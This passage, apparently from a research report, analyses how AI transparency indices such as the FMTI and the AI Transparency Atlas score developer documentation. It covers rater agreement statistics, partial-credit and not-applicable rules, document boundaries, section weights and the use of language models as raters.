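Angulo and colleagues describe the items on source material, timing and familiar patterns as untested rather than reliable, since the raters had mostly agreed that the information was absent. They consider three other items reliable enough for outsiders to use: how the test was run, whether test items were in the training data, and whether others could regenerate them. That seems generous for the item on how the test was run, because the raters gave the same mark less than half the time and the AC2 of 0.63 depends on half credit for marks one step apart. Agreement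 on the items about subgroups and finding answers during the test was poor by both coefficients, and rarity cannot explain that.

### Why pooling the items raised kappa

The combined kappa of 0.46 is higher than the kappa for any single item, which looks impossible for something that resembles an average. The reason is again the chance agreement. The observed agreement, with half credit included, is 0.759 whether one averages the eight items or pools all their marks. But the average chance agreement within items is 0.693, and for the pooled marks it is only 0.554:

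- Item by item: (0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) ≈ 0.21
- Pooled: (0.759 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) ≈ 0.46

Some of the eight items were nearly always absent, while almost every document at least mentioned how its test was run. Anyone who knows which item is being rated can therefore guess the mark quite well without opening the document. When agreement is calculated separately for each item, such guessing counts as chance. When the marks are pooled without regard to item, knowing that some kinds of information are rarer than others counts as rater skill. Angulo and colleagues report the pooled figure but rely on the item-by-item figures.

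The same problem affects the FMTI. Its kappa of 0.67 pools 100 items, and in 2023 no company earned a point on 18 of them. Two raters could match on most of those 18 by knowing that companies never disclose that information. Kappas calculated for each item would probably be lower on average, but they would also be very unstable because each would be based on only ten companies.

Kappa can fall when raters agree more often. When Angulo and colleagues counted "not applicable" as absent, raw agreement rose from 65% to 68%, but the pooled kappa fell from 0.46 to 0.36 because even more of the marks were zeros. Anyone comparing kappas from two projects therefore needs to know how common each mark was and whether the researchers pooled the items.

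### Where the outside raters parted ways

Some of the disagreement arose before the raters began scoring. The rule for identifying a document's first capability score was meant to be mechanical, but the two raters picked different tests in ten of the 35 documents they both accepted. In those ten, they were in effect scoring different passages.

The raters also disagreed about how much detail was enough. On 11 documents, one rater accepted the description of the software that ran the test, while the other recorded it as missing and gave a reason. The researcher who settled the disputes judged all 11 descriptions to be real but incomplete and gave each a 1.

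The item on finding answers during the test caused a different difficulty. A model with web access might look up the answers, but a model with no tools cannot, so the item does not apply to it. Partway through the study, one rater asked whether the item covered only internet access. The researchers told both raters that any route outside the model counts, including a file system or a searchable index. Both raters changed how they used the item, but they still disagreed on 18 documents. In ten of those cases they disagreed about whether the item applied, and neither rater was consistently stricter.

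Two careful raters disagreed even though they worked from identical wording, so Angulo and colleagues concluded that the manual should replace its prose explanation with a step-by-step procedure. They have written one for the form but have not yet tested it.

Agreement also varied by document type. The raters agreed on 75% of marks for system cards, compared with 60% for papers introducing tests and 59% for third-party reports. None of the system cards fully reported any of the eight pieces of information, so the raters often had little to disagree about. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that system cards are the clearest documents.

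### Why the FMTI team agrees more

The FMTI raters agreed on 89% of items in 2025, and the outside raters agreed on 65%. Part of the difference comes from the FMTI's use of yes-or-no questions, which leave fewer ways to disagree. Angulo and colleagues recalculated their results as if their own items had been yes-or-no too. Raw agreement rose to 73% when they separated any mention from none, and to 78% when they separated full reporting from everything else. So the simpler scale might account for a third to a half of the 24-point difference.

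The raters also started from different material. An FMTI rater receives a report with an entry for each item, and the company often wrote that entry with the item's definition in front of it. Wan and colleagues note that almost all of IBM's entries follow the format of the team's example. Many other entries are easy to score because the company acknowledges that it does not publish the information, as Amazon does on 33 items and Google on 30. If the raters had an average number of disagreements about Amazon and none concerned those 33 items, they disagreed on about 16% of Amazon's other items. Angulo and colleagues' raters had to find each passage themselves in documents not written with the checklist in mind.

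The FMTI's raters are on the team that wrote the items, so they also know what each item was intended to mean. This helps them score 13 companies consistently, but it makes it hard to tell how much of their agreement comes from the written definitions and how much from conversations within the team. A regulator or journalist using the items would have only the written definitions, and might agree with a colleague less often than the FMTI's raters agree with each other.

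These explanations are hard to separate because the two projects differ in all of these respects, and the contamination items may also be harder to score. A direct test would give outsiders the FMTI's compiled reports and written definitions and compare their scores with the team's. If the outsiders also matched the team on nearly 90% of items, the definitions would explain the agreement.

### What medical raters have found

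Medical researchers have faced these problems for much longer, and their results vary as widely. The Jadad scale gives a clinical trial report up to five points for its description of random assignment, blinding, and dropouts. Although the scale was short and widely used, Clark and colleagues found in 1999 that agreement between raters had a kappa of just under 0.4. The item on dropouts was badly understood and caused a large part of the disagreement. When they left it out, kappa rose to between 0.5 and 0.6.

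Low agreement on a first attempt doesn't prove that a checklist is unusable, because raters can agree much more after revising their instructions. In a review of head and neck cancer research, raw agreement was 65.8% at first, almost the same as in Angulo and colleagues' study, and rose to 92% after the raters revised their guide. A 2026 review of trials of generative AI reported a kappa of 0.81.

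These gains may not come from the revised guide itself, however. If raters revise a guide together and then score articles they have already discussed, they may be remembering the answers. Angulo and colleagues left out their practice documents for this reason. Even with new articles, raters may rely on a shared understanding that they never wrote into the guide. The strongest evidence for a revised guide would come from new raters scoring new documents.

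### What consensus scoring hides

In most projects, the two raters discuss their disagreements and publish only the answers they settle on, not their original marks. Discussion is a good way to catch slips, such as a passage that one rater missed, but it also makes every item in the final table look equally certain. A reader of the 2025 FMTI scores cannot tell which points were among the 138 disagreements.

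An answer that two raters settle on through discussion may not be repeatable. They can agree because one had the better argument, or because one was more senior or more stubborn, and another pair might agree on the opposite answer. The agreement rate between two individual raters does not measure how repeatable a consensus is. To measure that, a project would need two separate pairs to score the same companies and then compare the pairs' final answers.

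Raters can agree with each other and still score companies inconsistently. Two raters might both accept a vague answer from one company in July and both reject a similar answer from another company in August, and their agreement rate would still be perfect. The FMTI team looked for such cases and changed a small number of scores late in the process so that the same standard applied to every company.

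Angulo and colleagues report their raters' disagreements in detail. The two raters each gave 280 marks on the 35 documents they shared, and they disagreed on 98. An author who had done no rating settled these in random order, after the agreement figures had been calculated and saved. This author chose the higher mark 50 times, the lower one 37 times, and in four cases a mark that neither rater had given. The author knew the study's hypotheses, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness.

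They then worked out how much these decisions could have changed the results. After the disputes were settled, 39% of documents fully reported results by subgroup, but the figure could have been from 14% to 51% if the disputes had been resolved differently. The FMTI could publish a similar range for each company with little extra work, since it already has both raters' marks.

### Language models as raters

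Scoring documents by hand is slow. The 2025 FMTI took its team a year, including designing the items and corresponding with companies. Language models can read the same documents in minutes, and projects already use them to find and judge evidence.

*AI Transparency Atlas* automates the whole process. For each part of its framework, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the software writes search queries and sends them to a commercial search service. It collects passages, with their sources, from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Its three language models read the passages separately and vote on whether the information is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 AI models this way cost less than $3.

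At that price, someone could rescore every model each week. But the Atlas team reports neither a comparison with human raters nor how often the three language models agreed with one another. It describes the pipeline as validated because the software worked on many types of model and documentation, which doesn't show that its labels are right. Some details of the procedure are also unclear. With three labels and three language models voting, each can pick a different label, and the paper gives no rule for that case. The text refers to 23 parts of the framework while the table of weights lists 36, so someone trying to repeat the scoring would have to guess which is correct.

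The FMTI team used a language model more cautiously. It built a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and ran it on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each item, the agent could search the company's websites and related pages up to ten times and could read PDF files in full. It returned the evidence it found, a list of what was missing, a score of 0 or 1, and a reason for the score. The team used the evidence but made all the scoring decisions itself.

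On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 items per company, and the human team found information that the agent had missed on eight. About two thirds of the agent's additional findings concerned how people use the models and what happens after release, where the relevant facts are scattered over many web pages. The agent did worse on data and computing power, where it missed something on about three items per company and found something new on only one item for every two companies. Wan and colleagues think it did worse there because those items require close reading of a few long documents.

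The human searchers usually erred by overlooking something. The agent did this too, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and it often took an expert to notice. Its answers were much longer than the team's, which gave it more opportunities to include something irrelevant.

The comparison also showed that the human team's search had missed relevant information on 13 out of 100 items for these six companies. Across all 13 companies, the team's two raters disagreed on 10.6 out of 100 items. The search may therefore affect the totals as much as the rating does, although not every missed passage would have changed a score.

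The team compared the evidence that the agent and the humans found, not the scores they would have given. The result therefore supports using an agent to look for evidence, but it does not show whether the agent can decide if that evidence earns a point. The agent did produce scores that the team could compare with its own.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT Reporting Guidelines in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) had several language models check 150 trial reports against CONSORT and compared their answers with an expert consensus. Even the best models had a kappa of only about 0.28. They were good at recognizing items that an article reported, but poor at noticing that an item was missing or did not apply. Those models are now well out of date and current ones may do much better, but the pattern is still worth testing for, because a rater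 who overlooks omissions will score incomplete documents too high.

### Why agreement among models is not accuracy

Agreement among three language models does not prove that they are right, because models that make the same mistakes can agree more often and be less accurate as a group. Suppose each model answers 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, any two of them will match on 68% of items, and the majority will be right on about 90%. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, they will match on every item, but the majority will be right on only 80%.

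Language models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They learn from much of the same text, and they may all give credit to a confident paragraph that contains no facts. In the Atlas pipeline they also read the same search results. If the search misses the page on child safety testing, all three models should agree on the wrong answer, "absent". Agreement between three runs of one model is even weaker evidence of accuracy, since it measures only how much that model's answers vary.

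Human raters can share mistakes too, particularly if they trained together, so a high kappa between two people does not prove their scores are accurate. Comparing a language model with experts is more informative, but it measures only how closely the model matches those experts. The researchers who tested language models on the STROBE checklist measured only agreement because they had no answer key.

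A project can make a partial answer key by editing documents, so that the correct answer for each edited item is known in advance. It could delete the sentence in a system card that states how many attempts the model had at each question, then check whether the raters notice. It could also insert a clear disclosure where there was none, or replace a specific statement with a vague one of the same length. The test works equally well for human and language-model raters.

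## Re-scoring under other rules: partial credit and items that do not apply

Two raters who agree about every passage in a system card will still reach different totals if they award points by different rules. They have to decide how much a half-answered item is worth, how to handle an item that does not apply to the document, and whether to read the papers and web pages that the card links to.

### What a half-reported item is worth

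Medical researchers have never agreed on one rule for scoring checklist items. Logullo and colleagues cited three studies that scored items yes or no, 15 that used three options (usually with a middle one for partial reporting), and three that used longer scales. They asked how anyone could compare results across studies that weight the same item differently.

Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues (2023) examined 148 recent studies of adherence to CONSORT or one of three other major guidelines in *Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported*. Of these studies, 66 scored items yes or no, 61 used several levels, two mixed the approaches and 19 did not state what they did. Only 14 explained their coding well enough for someone else to repeat it. Six studies concluded that reporting in their field was adequate, but none of them explained how they had coded the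 items, so readers can't tell whether these studies looked at better articles or used easier rules.

One common rule gives half a point for partial reporting. In *Using the RIGHT statement to evaluate the reporting quality*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied this rule to 539 documents that advise doctors on treatments in traditional Chinese medicine. One item covers details about the people who wrote the advice. Nearly 98% of the documents gave some details, but fewer than 5% gave all. The item scores under 5% if only full reports count, about 98% if any mention counts, and about 50% with half credit. The raters had agreed almost perfectly in practice rounds, so better training would not have removed these differences.

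Other researchers split an item into questions and credit the item only if every answer is yes. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 74 reports of medical trials, using CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT for trials of AI systems. The item on the system's output became one question, the item on its version became six, and the item on poor-quality input data became eight, although some of these questions apply only in certain cases.

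This rule makes items with more questions harder to satisfy. A report with an 80% chance of answering any given question, independently of the others, has a 26% chance of satisfying an item with six questions and a 17% chance with eight. In the actual results, at least 80% of reports satisfied the item on output, 23% satisfied the item on version, and none satisfied the item on poor-quality data. The number of questions may explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. The items on output and on access to the AI system or its code each had a single question, yet only 42% of reports satisfied the item on access.

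A longer scale can record more differences between documents. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, studied what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of 26 code-writing models, on 20 topics such as licences, energy use and workers' pay. For each topic, a language model answered five questions about a document:

1. Does it mention the topic at all?
2. Does it go beyond a bare mention?
3. Does it specify an object, process or party?
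4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something an outsider could verify, such as a link or a figure?

Each topic's score is the number of yes answers before the first no. Averaging these scores treats every additional yes as equally valuable. A model whose documents barely mention all 20 topics averages 1 out of 5, the same as a model with full evidence on four topics and nothing on the other 16.

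TRIPOD's developers use a scoring form that breaks items into specific elements. They recommend that other groups do the same, word each element unambiguously, and decide in advance when it applies. If every study used the same form, readers could compare the results, but they would still have to decide whether the form was too strict or too lenient.

### One audit under several rules

Angulo and colleagues published separate rates for full reporting and for any mention, so anyone can re-score their audit under another rule. The rates cover 38 documents, after an arbiter had settled the raters' disagreements. The two items that documents fully reported most often show how much the rule matters:

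| Information sought | Full reports only | Half credit | Any mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results by subgroup | 39% | 48.5% | 58% |
| How the test was run, and with how much effort | 13% | 52.5% | 92% |

Results by subgroup come first under the strict rule and second under the other two. The marks are the same in every column. If F is the share of documents that fully report an item, M is the share that at least mention it, and w is the value of a partial report, the score is:

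s = F + w(M − F)

The two items tie when w is about 0.43, so subgroup results rank first if a partial description is worth 40% of a full one, but how the test was run ranks first if it is worth 50%. Half a point is a convenient choice, but nobody has shown that a partial description is half as useful to readers as a full one.

The scoring rule also changes the average across all eight items, which is about 11% if only full reports count, 24% if partial reports get half credit, and 37% if any mention counts. A journalist could describe the same 38 documents as disclosing either about a tenth of what they should or more than a third.

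Changing the scoring rule can reverse a comparison between kinds of document. The next table shows the scores for reporting how the test was run. The last row counts how many of five details a document gave: an identifiable software setup, its version, the budget, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined those attempts into a result.

| Rule | 12 system cards | 19 papers introducing tests | 7 third-party reports |
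|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports only | 0% | 21% | 14% |
| Half credit | 50% | 58% | 43% |
| Any mention | 100% | 95% | 71% |
| Share of the five details | 20% | 46% | 20% |

Before the study, Angulo and colleagues predicted that system cards would report this information more often than papers introducing tests. Under their strict rule, the papers reported it more often, by 21 percentage points. If any mention had counted, the system cards would have had the higher rate, but only because one of the 19 papers did not mention the subject.

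The last row shows how little a mention can contain. System cards gave one of the five details on average, so half credit awards them 50% for about a fifth of the information. Counting details avoids this problem but treats all five as equally useful. An outsider who does not know what software ran the test may be unable to repeat it, however many of the other details the card provides. Angulo and colleagues allowed for this by requiring an identifiable setup, plus at least two other details, for a full mark. (The counts of details cover only five of the seven third-party reports.)

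The two raters agreed about equally well under the strict and lenient rules, so reliability gives little reason to prefer either. The choice depends more on what the reader needs. A researcher who wants to repeat a test needs the strict score, but any mention may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether developers acknowledge the subject.

### The threshold inside a yes-or-no item

The FMTI scores each item yes or no, but companies disclose some things only partly, so its team has to decide how much disclosure earns a yes. For 2025, Wan and colleagues raised that threshold on several items. They required more specific descriptions of what a model can do and clarified the standard for reproducibility, which had been unclear in earlier editions. A company now earns the point for a reproducible evaluation only if it publishes both the code and the prompts.

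Three items use this standard, one each for tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. A company that published all its prompts but none of its code would get zero on all three, the same as a company that published nothing. Half credit would give the first company 1.5 points. The strict rule hides the difference between the two companies, but it gives each point a clearer meaning, because a reader who sees a yes knows that the materials for repeating the test are public.

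The team relaxed other requirements. It used to ask about every source of training data but now asks only about the five largest, and it was lenient about how companies identified those five. The 2025 total therefore combines stricter standards on some items with easier ones on others.

### Items that do not apply

Some checklist items do not apply to every document. Engel, Testa and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in prehabilitation*, give an example from research on programmes that prepare patients for surgery. One item requires a description of any exercise done at home. Suppose 25 of 50 exercise trials include home exercise, and 20 of those 25 describe it properly. Engel and colleagues exclude the trials without home exercise, so the item scores 20 out of 25, or 80%. Counting the excluded trials as failures would lower the score to 20 out of 50,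 or 40%, while giving them the point would raise it to 45 out of 50, or 90%.

The same calculation works on real data. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction* applied TRIPOD to 26 studies that used brain scans to predict a chemical marker in tumours. The item on how researchers calculated predictions when validating a model applied to 13 of the studies, and only one of those reported it. In Angulo and colleagues' audit, the item on whether a model could find answers during the test applied to 21 of the 38 documents, and only one of those reported it fully.

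| Item | Dropped if not applicable | Counted as zero | Awarded the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home exercise (invented figures) | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Calculating predictions in validation | 8% | 4% | 54% |
| Finding answers during the test | 5% | 3% | 47% |

Dropping an item that does not apply shows how many of the documents that could have reported it did, which is usually what readers want to know. Counting it as zero penalises developers for leaving out information that does not exist. Awarding the point can make an item look well reported when almost nobody has reported it, as in the last two rows.

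The rule for scoring items that do not apply can also change a ranking. Suppose all ten items on a checklist apply to one company, which reports six of them. Only six items apply to a second company, which reports four. If raters drop the four items that do not apply, the second company leads 67% to 60%. If they give it credit for those items, it leads 80% to 60%. If they count those items as zero, it trails 40% to 60%.

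A drawback of dropping items is that someone has to decide which ones do not apply. TRIPOD's developers, whom Logullo and colleagues quote, wrote that "Determining applicability is subjective and requires interpretation". They had the most trouble scoring items with phrases such as "if relevant", and they thought these items could reduce agreement between raters.

The item on finding answers during the test shows how serious this can be. For ten documents, Angulo and colleagues' raters disagreed about whether the item applied, and the arbiter decided every time that it did. If the arbiter had decided the other way each time, the item would have applied to 11 documents instead of 21. The share of documents with a full report could have ranged from 0% to 45%, depending on how the arbiter settled all the disputes about this item.

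Sometimes a document does not contain enough information to decide whether an item applies. Engel and colleagues had this difficulty with three CONSORT items, which cover changes to a trial's methods, changes to its outcomes, and analyses done before the trial ended. If an article mentions no changes, the researchers may have made none or may not have reported them. A system card that does not mention licensed training data leaves the same doubt. The developer can remove that doubt with one sentence saying that it used none, as several companies did for the 2024 FMTI when they stated that they had used no human labour to create training data.

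An item can also fit a whole class of documents badly. A CONSORT-AI item requires researchers to state minimum requirements for input data, such as image resolution. Almost all the trials that Ko and colleagues reviewed tested language models, and it is hard to say what minimum quality a patient's typed question should meet. The reviewers still treated the item as applicable to 73 of the 74 reports, and three satisfied it. Ko and colleagues argue that some of the low scores come from items that do not match how generative AI works, rather than from careless reporting. If they had exempted the trials that the item did not suit, its score might have been much higher, but it would have been based on far fewer reports.

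Angulo and colleagues faced a similar choice with the item on whether outsiders can regenerate a test's questions. A developer that uses someone else's test may have no control over this. The researchers still applied the item to everyone who published a score, because any evaluator can state whether the test's creators have released a way to make new questions. None of the 12 system cards stated this, and all got zero. A rule that applied the item only to a test's creators would have exempted most of them.

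The FMTI always divides by 100, so it never drops an item. A company that does not hold the required information can still earn the point by saying so and naming whoever does. Three invented companies show the effect on the three items about energy, carbon emissions and water. The first publishes all three figures. The second rents its computing power, says it does not have the figures and names its supplier. The third owns its data centres and publishes nothing. Under the FMTI's rule, the first two companies get three points each and the third gets zero. If only published figures counted, the second company would also get zero.

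### Where the document ends

A rater who cannot find something in a model card may find it in a paper that the card cites. Projects differ in how much material they let raters consider. The FMTI counts almost anything a company has made public, while Angulo and colleagues' raters looked at only one test in a single document, even if the document described another test better.

Xu and colleagues measured how much the boundary matters by scoring the same models several times. They first scored the model cards alone, then added the publishers' own documents that the cards refer to, and then added documents by other organisations, such as dataset descriptions. They used 77 documents in total. For each topic, a model received the highest score that any of its documents earned.

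| Documents included | Mean score out of 5 | Rank of IBM's Granite models | Rank of Google's CodeGemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards alone | 1.77 | 6th | 2nd |
| Plus the publisher's own documents | 2.71 | 4th | 5th |
| Plus other organisations' documents | 2.82 | 1st | 5th |

The ranks are among ten model families. Adding documents can never lower the mean, because each model keeps its highest score, so only the size of the increase is informative. The share of topics with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the gain came from publishers' documents that the model's web page lists in a standard format, which software can follow automatically. A language model did the scoring and matched human raters' scores exactly in about 76% of cases.

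The choice of documents also affected whether disclosure seemed to be getting better or worse. Xu and colleagues looked for changes of at least three points on a topic between successive releases. The model cards alone showed 14 declines and seven improvements. With all the documents included, there were seven declines and 16 improvements, although two of the improvements came from a paper that does not describe the model in question. For the OLMo models, a decline appeared only in the wider search. None of the four model cards gives any evidence on carbon emissions, but the technical reports for the first two versions contain figures and the report for the third does not.

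Reading more documents creates more chances to credit a model with the wrong evidence. StarCoder2-15B got full marks on emissions because its card cites a paper that reports emissions, but only for two smaller models. The paper says an estimate for the 15B model will follow. Removing such evidence about sibling models barely changed the overall mean, which fell from 2.71 to 2.70, but the correction matters to someone who wants to know about one of the affected models. Taking the highest score can also hide a conflict between sources. For Code Llama, the model card gives 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training nine models, while a later version of the paper gives 228.55 tonnes for 12.

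The last part of Granite's rise to first place came from documents that IBM did not write. The models got full marks on fair wages and working conditions after Xu and colleagues added other organisations' descriptions of the datasets the cards refer to. One of these, from the chip company NVIDIA, names the standards a contractor uses to set its workers' pay but doesn't give the wages themselves. A buyer who wants to know what information exists about the model can fairly count this description, but counting it in a comparison of how open the companies are would give IBM credit for NVIDIA's disclosure.

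## Comparisons between scoring schemes: item choice, weights and changing lists

Raters who follow identical rules will still reach different totals if they start from different lists. Peter Jüni and colleagues showed how much the list can matter in *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999). They used 25 quality scales to rate 17 trials comparing two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in surgical patients. For each scale, they divided the trials into high-quality and low-quality groups and checked in each group whether low-molecular-weight heparin protected patients better than standard heparin.

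| Number of scales | High-quality trials | Low-quality trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No clear advantage | Clear advantage |
| 7 | Clear advantage | No clear advantage |
| 12 | Similar result in both groups | Similar result in both groups |

A doctor who trusted only the high-quality trials could have preferred low-molecular-weight heparin or seen no reason to, depending on the scale used to rate the trials. Those rated high-quality on one scale showed 37% fewer clots with it, while those rated high-quality on another showed 10% fewer, a difference that could easily have been chance.

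The total scores were not significantly associated with the size of the drug's apparent benefit, but one of the three features that Jüni and colleagues examined separately was. Trials in which the people checking for clots knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average, though this estimate is rough (the interval runs from 1% to 57%). Single features don't always predict treatment effects either. A later analysis of 276 trials, cited in *Quality of studies included*, found no association between treatment effects and either double blinding or concealed allocation.

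The scales disagreed partly because their developers had different ideas of quality. A review of 25 scales, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias*, found that they had between 3 and 34 components each and often did not define quality. Many scales also give points for clear reporting or ethics approval. *Failure of a numerical quality assessment scale to identify potential risk* points out that a biased trial can therefore get a high rating if its authors describe it well.

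### What a sum can hide

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland was harsher, calling quality scoring "perhaps the most insidious form of subjectivity masquerading as objectivity" in a 1994 article that the University of Bristol quotes. In *On the Bias Produced by Quality Scores in Meta-analysis* (2001), he and Keith O'Rourke made the statistical objection that different flaws push a trial's result in different directions and by different amounts, so adding them up discards information the reader needs.

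Suppose one flaw makes a drug look 10 points better than it is and another makes it look 10 points worse. If a checklist gives one point for avoiding each flaw, a trial with either flaw scores 1 out of 2. If the two flaws are equally common, trials scoring 1 will on average give the same result as trials scoring 2, and someone comparing totals will conclude that quality makes no difference. Totals can also make quality appear to affect results when it doesn't. If newer trials more often mention ethics approval and also happen to use a lower dose, trials with high scores will show a smaller benefit because of the dose.

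A study comparing AI disclosure scores with later incidents could have the same problem. The FMTI awards a point for publishing a model's weights, which may make misuse easier, and a point for publishing the results of risk tests, which may make misuse rarer. These effects could offset each other, so the study could find no link between total scores and incidents even if both effects were real.

### How weights reverse two companies

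Even a plain count weights its items, because it implicitly treats them all as equally important. The *AI Transparency Atlas* sets its weights explicitly, giving 25% of the total to a section on safety evaluation and 20% to one on critical risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Atlas team says that it set priorities by importance for safety and governance, but it describes no survey or calculation behind the numbers.

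Section scores on the *AI Transparency Atlas* website show how these weights affect the comparison between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. The models tie on three of the eight sections. The last two columns show how many points each of the other five adds to or subtracts from Google's lead.

| Section | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Atlas weight | Effect with Atlas weights | Effect with equal weights |
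|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 100% | 93.3% | 15% | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 100% | 40% | 5% | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Intended use | 100% | 70% | 10% | +3.0 | +3.8 |
| Critical risk | 70% | 80% | 20% | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| Safety evaluation | 76% | 100% | 25% | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| Google's lead | | | | −1.0 | +7.8 |

GPT-5 scores 87 to Gemini 3 Pro's 86 with the Atlas's weights, but 84 to 92 if every section counts the same. Even moving two percentage points of weight from safety evaluation to intended use puts Gemini 3 Pro very slightly ahead.

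Weighting all sections equally is no more neutral than using the Atlas's own weights, because it would give risk mitigations, a section with one item, as much weight as safety evaluation, which has nine.

Weights can also affect which gaps look largest across the whole industry. The Atlas team concludes that the largest gaps in documentation concern safety, because the 50 models it scored lost a total of 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth four points. If scoring is all-or-nothing, as the website states, 37 of the 50 models lost the points on deceptive behaviour. The item on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, is worth only one point. Even if all 50 models had omitted it, they would have lost only 50 points, and the gap would have looked much smaller. Counting how many models omit each item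 would avoid this problem.

### A weight is not the same as influence

An item's published weight can be a poor guide to its effect on a ranking. An item that every company satisfies raises all the totals equally, whatever its weight, so it does not change the ranking. For example, Wan and colleagues report that every company in the 2025 FMTI earned the points for terms of use and a change log.

*Ratings and Rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) examined six well-known composite scores, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. It compared each component's official weight with how much of the variation in the total that component could account for. The two often differed widely. A component has more influence if companies or countries differ a lot on it, and if it is correlated with the other components. In some cases, because of these correlations,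 no set of positive weights could have given the components their intended importance.

A simpler measure that serves the same purpose is the share of the variance in the total that comes through each section:

sᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, T) / var(T)

Here wᵢ is the section's weight, xᵢ is a model's score on it and T is the model's total. The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The next table gives them for eight models on the Atlas website.

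| Section | Official weight | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 64% |
| Critical risk | 20% | 21% |
| Model details | 15% | −1% |
| Model data | 15% | 6% |
| Intended use | 10% | 12% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 0% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | −1% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 0% |

Safety evaluation has a quarter of the weight but accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance, because scores on it range from 16% to 100%. Model details has more than half the weight of Safety evaluation but almost no influence. A slightly negative share means that models scoring well on that section tended to have lower totals. A reader who sees only the official weights would badly misjudge why one model scores above another, although the figures would change with other models, and three of these eight come from Google.

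Items that depend on each other add another hidden weight. *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool* describes this problem in its own checklist for health studies. A study that does not follow a group of people over time misses the item for doing so, and the item on how many people stayed to the end then cannot apply. This was one reason for dropping the total score. Likewise, a company that never releases its test code loses all three of the FMTI's points for reproducible tests through one decision.

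### When weights hardly matter

The choice of weights may not matter much. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Howard Wainer, 1976) showed that replacing carefully estimated weights with equal ones usually reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, provided that the items all point in the same direction and are positively correlated. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) argued that people are good at choosing which variables matter but poor at combining them in their heads. Simply adding up the right variables often predicted outcomes better than experts did.

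The effect of correlation is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose k sections all have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation, r̄. The correlation between the equally weighted total and a total with weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, is then:

√[ (r̄ + (1 − r̄)/k) / (r̄ + (1 − r̄)Σwᵢ²) ]

For the Atlas's eight weights, Σwᵢ² is 0.165. If the section scores were uncorrelated, the weighted and equally weighted totals would have a correlation of 0.87. With a modest average correlation between sections (r̄ = 0.3), it would be 0.97. The more strongly the section scores correlate, the less the choice of weights matters.

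Accounting researchers have long scored annual reports much as people now score system cards, and their results mostly support Wainer. Chow and Wong-Boren, in *Voluntary Financial Disclosure by Mexican Corporations* (1987), had bank loan officers rate the importance of 24 items, then scored 52 companies with and without those ratings as weights. Both sets of scores showed that larger companies disclosed more. Many later studies have used plain counts because of such findings.

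The FMTI ranking is similarly robust. Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage on 15 of the index's subdomains, which together contain 89 of the 100 items. Averaging these percentages gives every subdomain the same weight, whether it has 12 items or four, but barely changes the order of the 13 companies. Amazon moves ahead of Google, Meta ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI ahead of Midjourney, with which it had tied. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.99, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The first two pairs were also the ones that a second rater was most likely to reverse.

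The Atlas ranking is less robust to changes in section weights. For the eight models above, the rank correlation between the official order and the order with equal section weights is 0.76, and GPT-5 falls from second place to fifth. Wainer's conditions don't hold because the spread of scores varies greatly between sections and some sections hardly correlate with the rest.

Wainer and Dawes were also predicting outcomes they could check afterwards, such as students' grades. A disclosure score has no such outcome. A high correlation between two totals also doesn't help a reader who cares about one subject. For example, Writer scores 72 on the FMTI and OpenAI 35, but on the ten items about risks and the safeguards built into the model, Writer earns four points and OpenAI seven. No modest change of weights would put OpenAI ahead overall, but someone who wants to know about safety would do better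 to use only those ten items.

### Why xAI scores 14 or 80

xAI ties for last place on the 2025 FMTI with 14 out of 100, but the Atlas team scores it near 80%, among the best of all developers and level with Anthropic. Research on sustainability ratings offers a way to investigate why the two scores differ so much.

Agencies that rate how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders often disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Measurement, or how agencies assess a company within a category, made up 56% of the disagreement, because agencies use different indicators or mark them differently. Scope, or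 which categories agencies include, made up 38%, and weight, or how much each category counts, made up only 6%.

Part of the gap for xAI comes from comparing different models. The Atlas team's figure of about 80% is an average over xAI's models, while the FMTI covers only Grok 3. The Atlas website lists both Grok 3, which works out at 75.5%, and the newer Grok 4, at 93.5%. For Grok 3 alone, the gap between the Atlas and FMTI scores is still about 61 points.

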